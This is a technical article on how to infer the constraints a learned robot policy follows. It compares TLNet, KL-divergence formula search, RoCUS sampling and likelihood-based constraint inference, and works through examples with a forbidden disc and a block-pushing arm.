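None of these three definitions refers to the rule that the policy was trained to follow. The explanation that misses the obstacle has the highest conciseness and consistency of all the methods tested on the arm, and ties for first on strictness and accuracy. The Robot Navigation explanation contains the right constraint but scores lower on consistency, strictness and accuracy. Consistency is particularly easy to misread as a sign of correctness, because if the ten runs differ only in their starting weights, all ten will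 probably miss a constraint that barely shows in the data.

Accuracy is no better at revealing a missed obstacle, because describing the task alone is nearly enough to distinguish a trained policy from a random walk. The constraint added little in Robot Navigation. Two of the rival methods most often returned only "eventually, the robot is at the goal", and their accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for TLNet (standard deviation 0.01).

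These methods were NN-TLI, which removes weights one by one as long as accuracy doesn't fall, and STONE, which keeps only the three or five largest weights. Yuasa and colleagues ran both on the same network as TLNet to make the comparison fair. They also tested decision trees, which build an unweighted formula. Across all the environments, TLNet had up to 1.9 times the conciseness, 2.6 times the consistency and 2.0 times the strictness of the other methods, though the trees were more consistent in several versions of the flag game. TLNet's formulas are also much easier to read. For one flag-game policy, NN-TLI's most frequent formula had four groups of conditions in the constraint clause alone.

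On the arm, NN-TLI's most frequent constraint was that the block never drops, which again leaves out the obstacle. Both versions of STONE returned "always, the block is at the target", with an accuracy of 0.97. As Yuasa and colleagues point out, that is the task, and it cannot hold from the start because the arm first has to push the block to the target.

### Where the obstacle could have dropped out

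The filter is the first place to look. Yuasa and colleagues do not give the following calculation, but it follows from their definition. Suppose the trained arm never touches the obstacle, and a share $p$ of the random runs touch it at some point but not throughout. For the predicate "the gripper touches the obstacle", the shares of runs in which it is true always, sometimes and never are then

$$(0,\,0,\,1)\ \text{for the trained arm},\qquad (0,\,p,\,1-p)\ \text{for the random arm},$$

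and their cosine similarity is

$$S=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}.$$

The filter removes the predicate if $S\ge 0.99$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $S$ by $1-p$ turns this condition into $p/(1-p)\le\sqrt{1/0.99^2-1}\approx 0.1425$, or $p\le 0.1247$. The filter therefore keeps the predicate only if more than about 12.5 per cent of the random runs touch the obstacle, or at least 63 out of 500.

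| Random runs that touch the obstacle, out of 500 | Cosine similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | removed |
| 25 | 0.999 | removed |
| 62 | 0.9901 | removed |
| 63 | 0.9898 | kept |
| 125 | 0.949 | kept |

This threshold is high. If the trained arm never touches the obstacle in 500 runs and the random arm touches it in six, a two-sided Fisher's exact test already gives a p-value of about 0.03, yet the filter would discard the predicate even if the random arm touched the obstacle in 60 runs. A strict filter is useful for removing irrelevant predicates. When Yuasa and colleagues switched it off in one version of the flag game, conciseness fell from 0.41 to 0.29 and consistency from 0.33 to 0.17. But the filter only measures how differently a predicate behaves in the two sets, so it can't distinguish a constraint that the random arm rarely breaks from an irrelevant predicate.

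If the predicate did get through the filter, the smoothed version of "always" could still have hidden the contacts. Take an invented run of 200 steps in which "not touching" has a value of 0.5 at every step except one, where it is −0.5. The true minimum is −0.5, so the run violates the constraint. With $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothed score is

$$\frac{199\cdot 0.5\,e^{-1}-0.5\,e^{1}}{199\,e^{-1}+e^{1}}\approx 0.46,$$

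which is hardly different from the 0.5 of a run without any contact. With these values, the arm would have to touch the obstacle for 24 of the 200 steps before the score turned negative. A random arm that bumps into the obstacle and moves on would look as if it had obeyed the constraint. Smoothing probably also explains how "always, the block is at the target" could classify 97 per cent of runs correctly. If the block spends most of the run at the target, a leaning average can be positive even though the statement is false at the start.

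Minimizing the loss can also remove the constraint. In a random run without contact, the task clause has a negative score, say −0.5, but "always not touching" has a positive one, say 0.4. Their combined score is −0.37, and the run adds 0.69 to the loss. If the $G$ clause instead contains a condition that the random arm fails as badly as the task, the combined score is −0.5 and the run adds only 0.61. As long as contacts are rare, the loss therefore favors a second description of the task over the actual constraint. "The gripper touches the block or the block is at the target" is such a description, because a random arm will mostly fail it.

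Yuasa and colleagues do not report whether the filter removed the predicate or whether the predicate disappeared later, in training or pruning. They also don't report how many of the random runs touched the obstacle, which would show whether the filter could have removed the predicate. They tested TLNet without the filter only on the flag game. Running the same test on the arm would show whether training keeps the constraint when the filter does not remove the predicate.

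One of their results is hard to reconcile with a shortage of contacts. The decision tree returned the same formula for the arm every time, printed as $G(\neg\psi_{og})$, with an accuracy of 0.99. The paper defines no predicate $\psi_{og}$, but $\psi_{go}$ stands for contact between the gripper and the obstacle. If these are the same, the decision tree found the constraint that TLNet missed. But with equal numbers of trained and random runs, this single clause can reach an accuracy of 0.99 only if roughly 98 per cent of the random runs violate it. In that case contacts were common, and the filter would have kept the predicate. The label could be a misprint for a different predicate, or the tree could have used a larger distance than the one that counts as touching. Yuasa and colleagues do not discuss this entry, so their explanation for the missing constraint, which they call only likely,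 remains open to doubt.

In a poster on the same work, Yuasa and colleagues name two limitations. The approximate minimum and maximum affected which constraints TLNet inferred, and a constraint rarely violated in either set of trajectories is hard to detect by classifying the two sets. Their paper's closing section lists "improving negative data generation" as one direction for future work but proposes no specific method.

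They did try one alternative to the random walk. In the flag game with a red agent that goes for the flag, they generated comparison runs by always choosing the action that the trained policy was least likely to take. The results were about the same, with a consistency of 0.32 instead of 0.33 and no change in accuracy. They didn't try this with the arm, so the result is little evidence of what would happen there. An agent that always takes the least likely action is also unlikely to get far with the task, and it may never reach the situations in which the trained policy has to take care.

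### Choosing the comparison runs

A formula that separates two sets of runs can only contain what differs between them, so the choice of comparison runs determines what the explanation can include. The robot and the disc illustrate this. The following comparison is inferred from how Yuasa and colleagues' filter works, and they did not run anything like it.

Short random walks reach neither the disc nor the goal. With 500 of them as the comparison set, the filter keeps "at the goal", which has a cosine similarity of 0, and removes "in the disc", which has a similarity of 1. The explanation can therefore contain the task but not the constraint.

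If we replace the random walks with 500 runs of the unconstrained policy, which drives straight through the disc to the goal, the filter keeps "in the disc" because every comparison run enters the disc and no expert run does. But both policies reach the goal every time, so the filter removes "at the goal". The explanation can now include the constraint but not the task, and TLNet would have to fill its $F$ clause with something else.

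Mixing runs from the unconstrained policy with random walks avoids both problems. By the same calculation as before, "in the disc" is kept when more than 12.5 per cent of the comparison runs come from the unconstrained policy, and "at the goal" is kept when more than 12.5 per cent are random walks. A set of 500 therefore keeps both predicates if it has between 63 and 437 unconstrained runs.

| Comparison runs | Similarity for "at the goal" | Similarity for "in the disc" | The explanation can contain |
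|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random walks | 0 | 1 | the task |
| 500 unconstrained runs | 1 | 0 | the constraint |
| 250 of each | 0.71 | 0.71 | both |

The mixture also makes accuracy more informative. With 250 comparison runs of each kind, the formula "eventually at the goal" correctly accepts all 500 expert runs and rejects the 250 random walks, but it wrongly accepts the 250 runs through the disc. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, while the formula with both clauses gets 100 per cent. If the comparison runs were all random walks, the formula without the constraint would also get 100 per cent. These figures assume exact "always" and "eventually". With TLNet's smoothing, a comparison run would also have to stay in the forbidden region long enough to affect the score, and an arm that only brushes against an obstacle may not.

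The comparison runs could also improve over time. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a formula-learning network together with a policy that imitates the expert, inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The comparison runs then come from the imitating policy. Early on, this policy should fail at the task much as a random walk does. Once it can do the task, its remaining differences from the expert might include violations of the constraint, but only if the half-trained policy sometimes takes the forbidden shortcut. When it imitates the expert perfectly, there is no contrast left.

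Even a good mixture does not guarantee that the explanation will include the constraint. All the expert's runs go over the top of the disc and reach a height of about 1, whereas the unconstrained policy stays at height 0. "Eventually, the height is above 0.5" therefore separates the two policies as well as "never in the disc" does, and it is just as short. If the user's list of predicates includes both, the data give no reason to prefer the true constraint.

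An unconstrained policy also does not help with an idle constraint such as the second forbidden disc at $(5,6)$. Neither the straight line to the goal nor the short random walks enter that disc, so no mixture of the two contains a violation. The same would be true of the arm if its obstacle stood well to the side of the block's path.

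## Questioning the policy directly

Someone who can run the policy can test it in states that its recordings don't cover. Often the robot doesn't have to move, because many learned policies give a probability for each possible action in any state supplied as input. Yuasa and colleagues based their 2023 method on these probabilities.

### A policy for every candidate formula

The method looks for the formula whose best policy acts most like the policy to be explained, the *target policy*. Each candidate formula has an $F$ clause and a $G$ clause, and the program stores it as a string of $3N+2$ bits, where $N$ is the number of predicates. Three bits per predicate record whether it is negated, which clause it belongs to, and which of two groups it is in within that clause. The last two bits determine where each clause has "and" and where it has "or". Three predicates give 11 bits, but many strings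 encode the same formula, so there are only 96 different formulas. Every predicate has to appear in the formula, so an obstacle on the list cannot drop out of the explanation the way it did with TLNet, but it can end up in the wrong clause.

To score a candidate, the program converts it into an automaton, which tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled so far, and derives a reward from that. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy for this reward. The program compares this candidate policy with the target policy in randomly sampled states, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

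$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the candidate policy takes action $a$ in the given state, and $Q(a)$ is the same probability for the target policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies' probabilities are identical and large if the candidate policy favours actions that the target policy rarely takes.

Suppose the robot is at $(3,0)$, just in front of the disc, and can either veer or go straight. The expert veers with probability 0.95, and a candidate policy trained without the disc goes straight with probability 0.95. The divergence is $0.95\ln 19-0.05\ln 19\approx 2.65$. The divergence is 0 on open floor, where the expert and the candidate go straight with the same probability.

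The score of a formula is a weighted average of these divergences, and lower is better. The weight of a state is proportional to $1-H/H_{\max}$, where $H=-\sum_a Q(a)\log Q(a)$ is the entropy of the target policy's action probabilities and $H_{\max}$ is the maximum entropy. A state in which the target policy gives every action the same probability gets a weight of 0, and one in which it always takes the same action gets the full weight. The state in front of the disc, where the expert's action probabilities are 95% and 5%, gets 0.71 of the full weight.

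The program starts from a random formula, flips one bit at a time, scores each resulting neighbour and moves to the best. If no neighbour is an improvement, it also changes the neighbours' "and" and "or" bits. If that doesn't help, it continues from up to three of the best neighbours even though they score worse than the current formula. The search then restarts from other random formulas. When Yuasa and colleagues removed either of the two extra steps or the entropy weights, the search no longer found the correct formula.

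A correct formula can still score badly because it may have several best policies. The routes over and under the disc are equally short, so a policy trained on the correct formula may go under while the expert goes over, and the two then disagree where the disc affects the route. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained three policies per candidate in two of their three environments and kept the one with the highest entropy, which commits least to one route.

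### Catch-all formulas

A cheaper way to score a formula would be to count how many of the target policy's runs satisfy it. Yuasa and colleagues decided against this because "catch-all" formulas, which allow nearly everything, would get top marks. Take the predicates "at goal", "in disc" and "at wall", and the formula

$$F(\text{at goal})\wedge G(\neg\,\text{in disc}\;\vee\;\neg\,\text{at wall}).$$

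The $G$ clause only forbids being in the disc and at a wall at once, which is impossible if the disc is in the middle of the room. All 500 expert runs satisfy this formula. If the expert also keeps away from the walls, all 500 also satisfy the version with "and" in place of "or", so counting the runs that satisfy each formula can't distinguish them. But a policy trained on the version with "or" drives straight through the disc, so its actions differ from the expert's wherever the disc is in the way.

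That happens more often than one would guess from the recordings. If the room extends from $x=0$ to $10$ and from $y=-10$ to $10$, and we sample states evenly from the permitted floor, the disc at $(5,0)$ blocks the direct line to the goal from about 7 per cent of them. The idle disc at $(5,6)$, which left no trace in the recordings, blocks it from about 6 per cent. An expert that respects both discs turns aside in all of these states. Sampled states can thus expose a rare constraint, because the action probabilities include the swerve even if the robot seldom reaches a place where it would swerve.

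This is easy in two dimensions, but the block-pushing arm's state has 55 numbers, and few random combinations of them would put the gripper next to the obstacle. *ORCAID* (2026), a method that approximates policies with readable rules, avoids random sampling because it scales poorly with dimension. It clusters the states from the policy's own runs and samples around the cluster centres, so that heavily visited regions don't dominate. But the samples stay close to places the policy already visits and would not reach the idle disc.

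### What the search recovered

Yuasa and colleagues tested the search on capture-the-flag, on a car that has to park without hitting walls or another car, and on a robot that has to reach a goal among hazards and a vase. In each environment they trained a target policy on a known formula, so the correct explanation was known. For the robot, they also explained a second policy, trained on an ordinary reward that accounted for the goal and the hazards but not the vase.

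| Target policy | Candidate formulas | Searches that returned the best-scoring formula | Its $G$ clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 640 | 2 of 10 | blue not near red, or blue in its own territory |
| Parking | 96 | 3 of 8 | not near the other car and not near a wall |
| Robot, trained on a formula | 96 | 6 of 8 | not in a hazard and not at the vase |
| Robot, ordinary reward | 96 | 1 of 8 | not in a hazard |

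The search recovered the constraint in the first three rows, where the best-scoring formula is exactly the one used in training. A single search is much less reliable. Two of the parking searches ended with "eventually near a wall but not near the other car, and never at the goal", which is nearly the opposite of what the car learned.

The parking and robot results may also make the method look better than it is. The published divergence for the correct formula is exactly zero. Two separately trained networks would almost never agree exactly, so the candidate policy was probably identical to the target policy, perhaps because both came from the same random seed. Explaining a policy of unknown origin is harder, and only the last row tests that. The best formula there had a divergence of $3.0501\times10^{-4}$. Five of the eight searches ended with "eventually not at the goal, and always outside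 the hazards or away from the vase", at $3.0504\times10^{-4}$. Almost any run that starts away from the goal satisfies this second formula, yet its divergence was only a hundredth of a per cent higher, so a different sample of states might have reversed the order.

### Costs and a faster relative

The method has to train at least one policy per candidate. The ten capture-the-flag searches scored about 530 candidates in total, with three policies per candidate. The eight parking searches scored about 257 in total, although only 96 formulas exist, so trying every formula once would have required less training unless the program reused scores. Trying every formula quickly becomes impractical as predicates are added. The arm's eight predicates would give 67 million 26-bit strings, though many may encode the same formula. The user also has to supply the predicates, so the search can't produce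 "never in the disc" if "in the disc" isn't on the list.

The comparison leaves out states in which a run has already permanently violated the candidate formula. This is reasonable because a policy trained on the formula has nothing left to gain there, so its actions mean little. But the target policy's actions after a violation can be informative. If the robot starts inside the disc, a policy that treats the disc as forbidden might leave by the nearest edge, while an unconstrained one would continue towards the goal. The search never uses this difference when it scores a formula that forbids the disc.

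*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a policy for each candidate. Its tool, PriTL, needs a complete model of the environment with finitely many states. Combining this model with a policy gives a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. PriTL goes through formulas from short to long and calculates the probability that each chain satisfies them, without sampling runs. It accepts a formula if every desirable policy's probability of satisfying it is more than 0.05 higher than every undesirable policy's.

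In one test, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. Ten policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid the holes, and ten had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL tried 24 formulas in 1.77 seconds and returned "with probability above 0.76, never in a hole". The formula omits the campsite because both groups go there, just as the goal was omitted when all the comparison runs came from the unconstrained policy. After Roy and colleagues added contrast policies that only avoid holes, the formula became "no hole until the campsite", which covers the task but allows the agent to fall into a hole after reaching the campsite.

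PriTL is fast because it starts with much more information, namely the exact dynamics and contrast policies that lack the constraint. It can also miss rare violations. If one of the contrast policies falls into a hole in fewer than 5 per cent of its runs, "never in a hole" can't meet the 0.05 margin, so PriTL will not return it on its own.

### Sampling situations by behaviour

Instead of a formula, one can ask for examples of situations in which the robot comes close to an obstacle. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, treat this as a problem of Bayesian inference. A *task* $t$ is one particular situation, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and the prior $p(t)$ describes how likely it is where the robot will be used. The controller turns the task into a trajectory $\tau$, and a function $b$ measures the behaviour of interest. To find tasks in which $b$ is close to a chosen value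 $b^*$, RoCUS samples from the posterior

$$p(t,\tau\mid \hat b=b^*)\;\propto\;p(\hat b=b^*\mid t,\tau)\;p(\tau\mid t)\;p(t),$$

where $\hat b$ is $b$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the noise, nearly every task would have probability zero and the sampler would have nothing to guide it.

The value of $\sigma$ determines how strongly the method favours tasks that produce the target behaviour over tasks that are common. Suppose 99 per cent of tasks lead to a clearance of 0.5, 1 per cent lead to a clearance of 0, and the target is 0. The rare tasks make up more than 99.9 per cent of the posterior with $\sigma=0.1$, but only about 19 per cent with $\sigma=0.2$. RoCUS lets the user choose the share of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target and calculates $\sigma$ from that share.

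The sampling uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which changes the current task a little, runs the controller on the new task and compares the two posterior values. It always moves to the new task if its value is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old (with a correction if the proposed changes are not symmetric). Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per analysis, which took one to three hours, and discarded the first half. Running many tasks and keeping the most extreme ones works less well, because the extremes resemble each other more as the number of tasks grows.

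In one of their experiments, a robot crosses an arena with random obstacles, and they looked for arrangements in which it stays close to the straight line to its target. A neural network trained by imitation mostly passed the obstacles on the left, although nothing in its architecture favours one side, and it drove very close to them. They trace this to the demonstrations, which came from a path planner followed by a smoothing step that pulled the paths tight around the obstacles. In another experiment, a robot arm had to reach targets under either side of a T-shaped divider on a table, and one controller often failed. The targets it reached most successfully were all on the left. This suggested that other parts of the arm were catching on the divider, and keeping the arm farther from the divider greatly improved the controller.

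RoCUS defines clearance as the distance to the nearest obstacle averaged over the whole path, which makes it a poor measure for finding collisions. On the disc, the expert's route has an average clearance of 1.67 and the straight line through the centre has 1.60. The minimum distance along the path would be more suitable. The robustness of "always" uses this minimum, and RoCUS accepts such custom measures. The averaging may also partly explain why sampling for zero clearance lowered the imitation network's mean clearance only from 0.262 to 0.218.

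Newer work replaces the step-by-step sampler with a neural network that learns the posterior. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car collide at a junction. In one scenario, ordinary simulation had produced 1,028 collisions in 707.2 million runs, or about one in 688,000, so 500 recordings would almost certainly contain none. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to general-purpose robot arms, estimating which camera positions and object placements are associated with success. Their simulator also logs gripper collisions, so the same method could estimate which scenes are associated with touching an obstacle.

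### Avoiding obstacles only in familiar places

A policy may steer around obstacles in states like those it was trained on but drive into them elsewhere. Quartey describes a policy learned from demonstrations as a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one movement. Such a mapping produces some action even in situations that no demonstration resembles. Yang and colleagues tested π0.5, a leading robot policy, on two simple tasks and found that its success rate was 95 per cent when they moved the objects by up to 20 cm, but 62.5 per cent at up to 30 cm. They did not measure collisions in that test, but obstacle avoidance could fail in a similar way.

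Whether such a policy "has" the constraint depends on which states one counts, and the KL-based search settles this implicitly through the states it samples. Suppose a share $q$ of the sampled states in which a disc blocks the way are familiar. The policy veers with probability 0.95 in the familiar states and goes straight with probability 0.95 in the others. Averaged over all these blocked states, the divergence from the target policy is $2.65(1-q)$ for a candidate policy with the constraint and $2.65q$ for one without it. The search includes the constraint if $q$ is above one half and leaves it out if $q$ is below. Two people explaining the same policy can therefore get opposite answers because one of them sampled states from a larger room.

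A better explanation would be conditional: "always, if the robot is in the familiar region, it is not in the disc". The search can express this as "not in the familiar region or not in the disc", but only if the user thought to include "in the familiar region" as a predicate. RoCUS at least makes the choice of tasks explicit by requiring the user to write down a prior over them. Zhou and colleagues point out that the robot may end up somewhere unlike where its developers tested it, and that learned controllers can fail catastrophically there. For a hard constraint, it seems right to say that the policy lacks it if even one state the robot may end up in leads to a collision. "It avoids obstacles" is still a good description for predicting what the robot will do next in a familiar room.

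We can also check whether the obstacle affects the policy. In a simulator, we can remove the obstacle, leave everything else unchanged and calculate the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after. If the probabilities barely change anywhere near the obstacle, the policy isn't reacting to it, even if it has never violated the constraint. This test requires neither a formula nor a second policy. It doesn't work for a forbidden region, such as the disc, that the policy has memorised and that isn't part of its input.

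### The policy and its designer's intention

Explaining a policy differs from working out what its designer wanted. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does the latter, treating a demonstration as the noisy execution of a hidden task specification. If a robot brushes an obstacle in one run out of twenty, such a method can treat the contact as noise and still infer "avoid the obstacle". An explanation of the policy has to include the contact, because someone standing next to the robot needs to know about it. Likewise, an explanation of the imitation network should include its tendency to pass on the left, although nobody intended it.

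The best formula for the robot trained on an ordinary reward was "eventually at the goal or not at the vase, and never in a hazard". Yuasa and colleagues defend the odd first clause by noting that the robot reached the goal only about 60 per cent of the time and occasionally hit the vase, and that their method can't ignore a predicate. The formula is defensible as a description of that robot, but it would be useless as a specification for a new one, since a robot that stands still anywhere away from the vase and the hazards satisfies it immediately.

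The same distinction applies to the arm whose explanation left out the obstacle. If the arm would act the same without the obstacle, a formula that omits it describes the policy correctly, even though it doesn't describe what the researchers wanted the arm to learn.

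## What an unconstrained agent would have done

Someone who has only recordings of a robot can't test its policy in new states, but often knows what the robot was trying to achieve. Chou and colleagues showed in 2018 how to turn that knowledge into negative examples. Their argument has three premises:

1. The demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as the length of the path.
2. A cheaper trajectory was available. The robot could have followed it, and it met every known requirement of the task.
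3. The demonstrator did not take it.

If all three are true, the cheaper trajectory must violate a constraint that the learner doesn't know about.

### Paths shorter than the expert's

In the disc example, the expert drives 10.20 units from $(0,0)$ to $(10,0)$, while the straight line is 10 units long. The expert would have preferred any shorter path had it been allowed, so every path between these points that is shorter than 10.20 units is a negative example.

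All these paths lie inside an ellipse. A path through a point $P$ is at least as long as the distance from the start to $P$ plus the distance from $P$ to the goal. The points where this sum equals the expert's 10.2007 units form an ellipse with the start and the goal as its foci, and it reaches a height of

$$\sqrt{5.1003^2-5^2}\approx 1.01$$

on each side of the straight line. That is just enough to cover the disc, whose top is at height 1. The demonstration gives no information about anything outside the ellipse, such as the second forbidden disc at $(5,6)$, and further recordings of the same task don't change this. A task with a different start and goal has a different ellipse. To learn about the second disc, one could record an expert driving from $(0,6)$ to $(10,6)$.

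Inside the ellipse, we still can't tell which points are forbidden, because we know that a path violates the constraint but not where. The ellipse has an area of about 16.1 and the disc only 3.1, so about four fifths of the ellipse is ordinary floor. For example, the robot could drive to $(2,0.5)$ and then straight to the goal, covering 10.08 units. This path is a negative example, but $(2,0.5)$ is not forbidden.

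We can locate the forbidden point more precisely by changing less of the demonstration. Suppose we keep the expert's path except for the arc from $(4.8,0.98)$ to $(5.2,0.98)$, which we replace with a straight line. The new path is about 0.003 units shorter. The rest of it comes from the demonstration and is therefore safe, so the forbidden point must be on the new piece, which is 0.4 units long and at most 0.02 below the rim.

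Knowing the shape of the region helps even more. If the learner knows that the forbidden region is a disc around $(5,0)$, the demonstration rules out any radius above 1. It also rules out any radius below 1, because a path along the rim of a smaller disc would have been shorter than the expert's. This single recording therefore fixes the radius at 1. A disc around $(5,6)$ can't explain the detour, because it would need a radius of 6 to reach the straight line, and the recording comes within 5 units of its centre. The learner can reject this template, whereas a search for the tightest formula would have accepted it and returned a radius of 5.

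### Sampling trajectories and fitting a region

Most robots have too many dimensions for a drawing, so Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task's objective. The method treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. It starts from a better-scoring trajectory that meets the known requirements, picks a random direction, and moves a random distance along it without leaving the set of such trajectories. It repeats this from each new point, and in the long run the samples spread evenly over the set. The 2018 version requires the equations of motion. In 2019, Chou and colleagues replaced them with a simulator, which turns each sampled sequence of commands into a trajectory.

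The next step is to find a forbidden region that fits all the data. The 2018 method divides the space into cells and gives each cell $i$ a variable $o_i$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program then looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} o_i = 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} o_i\ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory. The first condition allows every cell that an expert visited, and the second forbids at least one cell on each cheaper trajectory.

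A test on a 5-by-5 grid shows how much the second condition contributes. Such a grid has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible forbidden regions. The true one was U-shaped, and Chou and colleagues counted how many regions remained possible after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| With cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

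The last three regions differ only in two cells. When the cost is path length, no further demonstration would distinguish them, because no task on this grid has a trajectory that is shorter than the demonstration and goes through just one of the two cells.

A cell is guaranteed to be forbidden if the program has no solution when that cell is marked as allowed. Chou and colleagues proved that if the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, every state that can be proved forbidden from the data is within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's boundary. The learner can attribute a violation to one state only if all the other states on the trajectory are known to be safe, so the forbidden state is one step from a safe one. The middle of a large obstacle therefore stays uncertain. Adding a preference for smooth regions to the program can fill in the middle, but those cells are not guaranteed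 to be forbidden.

The guarantee also depends on how finely the program samples each trajectory in time. If the samples skip the forbidden cell, the program has to mark another cell on the trajectory as forbidden instead. In a car simulation, this led it to mark a patch of permitted ground next to the obstacle.

The 2019 method can determine more of the interior because it assumes that the region consists of boxes or other simple shapes. Its guarantees hold if the user allows at least as many boxes as the true region needs. With too few, the program may mislabel states, although each box it returns still overlaps the true region. Chou and colleagues tested the method on the Fetch arm, in a simulated pushing task like the one in which TLNet missed the obstacle. The block's centre had to stay out of a rectangle on the table, and the program recovered the rectangle closely from two demonstrations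 and mislabelled no states. The arm can't move the block freely enough for the program to sample short changes to the path, so most of the precision came from the assumption that the region was a box. The problem was also easier than TLNet's because the program was given the cost function and the constraint changed the block's path.

### How much evidence an avoided region provides

Often several regions fit the data, and the integer program does not say which of them is most likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that the expert prefers trajectories with a high reward but doesn't always choose the best one:

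$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert is nearly perfect when $\beta$ is large and acts at random when $\beta=0$.

Suppose that a share $p$ of unconstrained runs would enter a certain region. Forbidding the region removes these runs and reduces $Z$ to $(1-p)Z$, so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. If $n$ independent demonstrations all avoid the region, they favour the constraint over no constraint by

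$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=10$, the factor is about 35. With $p=0.01$ and $n=500$, it is about 150, so recordings can give clear evidence even about a region that unconstrained runs seldom enter. For an idle constraint, $p$ is close to 0 and the factor stays close to 1 however many recordings there are. A clean record therefore has to be compared with how often unconstrained runs would enter the region.

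A factor of 150 is weaker evidence if the learner tests many regions. The probability that 500 unconstrained runs all miss a region that each enters with probability $p=0.01$ is 0.66 per cent. On a map with 1,000 such regions, all of them permitted, about seven would go unvisited by chance.

Maximising the likelihood without any limit leads back to "avoid everything never visited", because forbidding an unvisited place can never make the demonstrations less probable. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. Each constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature of the environment. After $i$ rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ constraints would remove. This bound is 75 per cent for two constraints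 and never falls below 63 per cent.

The search stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories by no more than a set threshold, which is 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's main experiments. In a deterministic environment, a constraint that a fraction $p$ of the currently predicted runs would violate reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes any constraint with $p$ below $1-e^{-0.1}\approx0.095$. This includes the constraint with $p=0.01$, even though 500 demonstrations favour it by 150 to 1. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but this also means that evidence for a rarely violated constraint can't build up as demonstrations are added.

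More demonstrations reduce false alarms. A permitted region with $p=0.1$ stays empty in 35 per cent of data sets with ten demonstrations, but in only 0.5 per cent of those with fifty. In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry found fewer false constraints when they used more demonstrations, and more false constraints when they lowered the threshold. From 100 demonstrations, their program found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban.

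They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the model of the unconstrained agent was based on real behavior. The program divided the floor into cells one foot wide and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every cell of the obstacle, because the cells it marked already made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells.

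On a grid, a program can calculate $p$ exactly. For continuous movements, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* estimates $p$ by training an unconstrained policy with reinforcement learning and counting how many of its sampled runs violate each candidate constraint.

### From unfamiliar states to a readable rule

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) also uses an unconstrained policy but produces a rule that a person can read. The method first trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on the states that the experts visited. The autoencoder reconstructs states poorly if they are unlike those in its training data. The method then trains a policy without the constraint and feeds the states it visits into the autoencoder. A large reconstruction error marks a state that the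 unconstrained policy visits but the experts rarely do, so that state becomes a negative example. A second network then learns a rule that separates the negative examples from the experts' states.

In the test, an agent had to cross a map from the bottom left to the top right while part of the map was closed. The learned rule marked a state as forbidden if $x<10.9$ and $y>7.6$. The test compared this region with the true one using *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The rule scored 0.86, the same as a disc of radius 0.93 inside a disc of radius 1.

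Baert and colleagues then replaced some of the experts with agents that ignored the constraint:

| Violating experts | Learned rule: forbidden if | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $x<10.9$ and $y>7.6$ | 0.86 |
| 10% | $x<11$ and $y>6.2$ | 0.81 |
| 20% | $x<10$ and $y>4.4$ | 0.67 |
| 30% | $x<10$ and $y>13.8$ | 0.40 |

They conclude that the method works with up to 20 per cent violators, but at that level the rule already forbids a wide strip of permitted floor. At 30 per cent it makes the opposite, more dangerous error of allowing much of the forbidden region.

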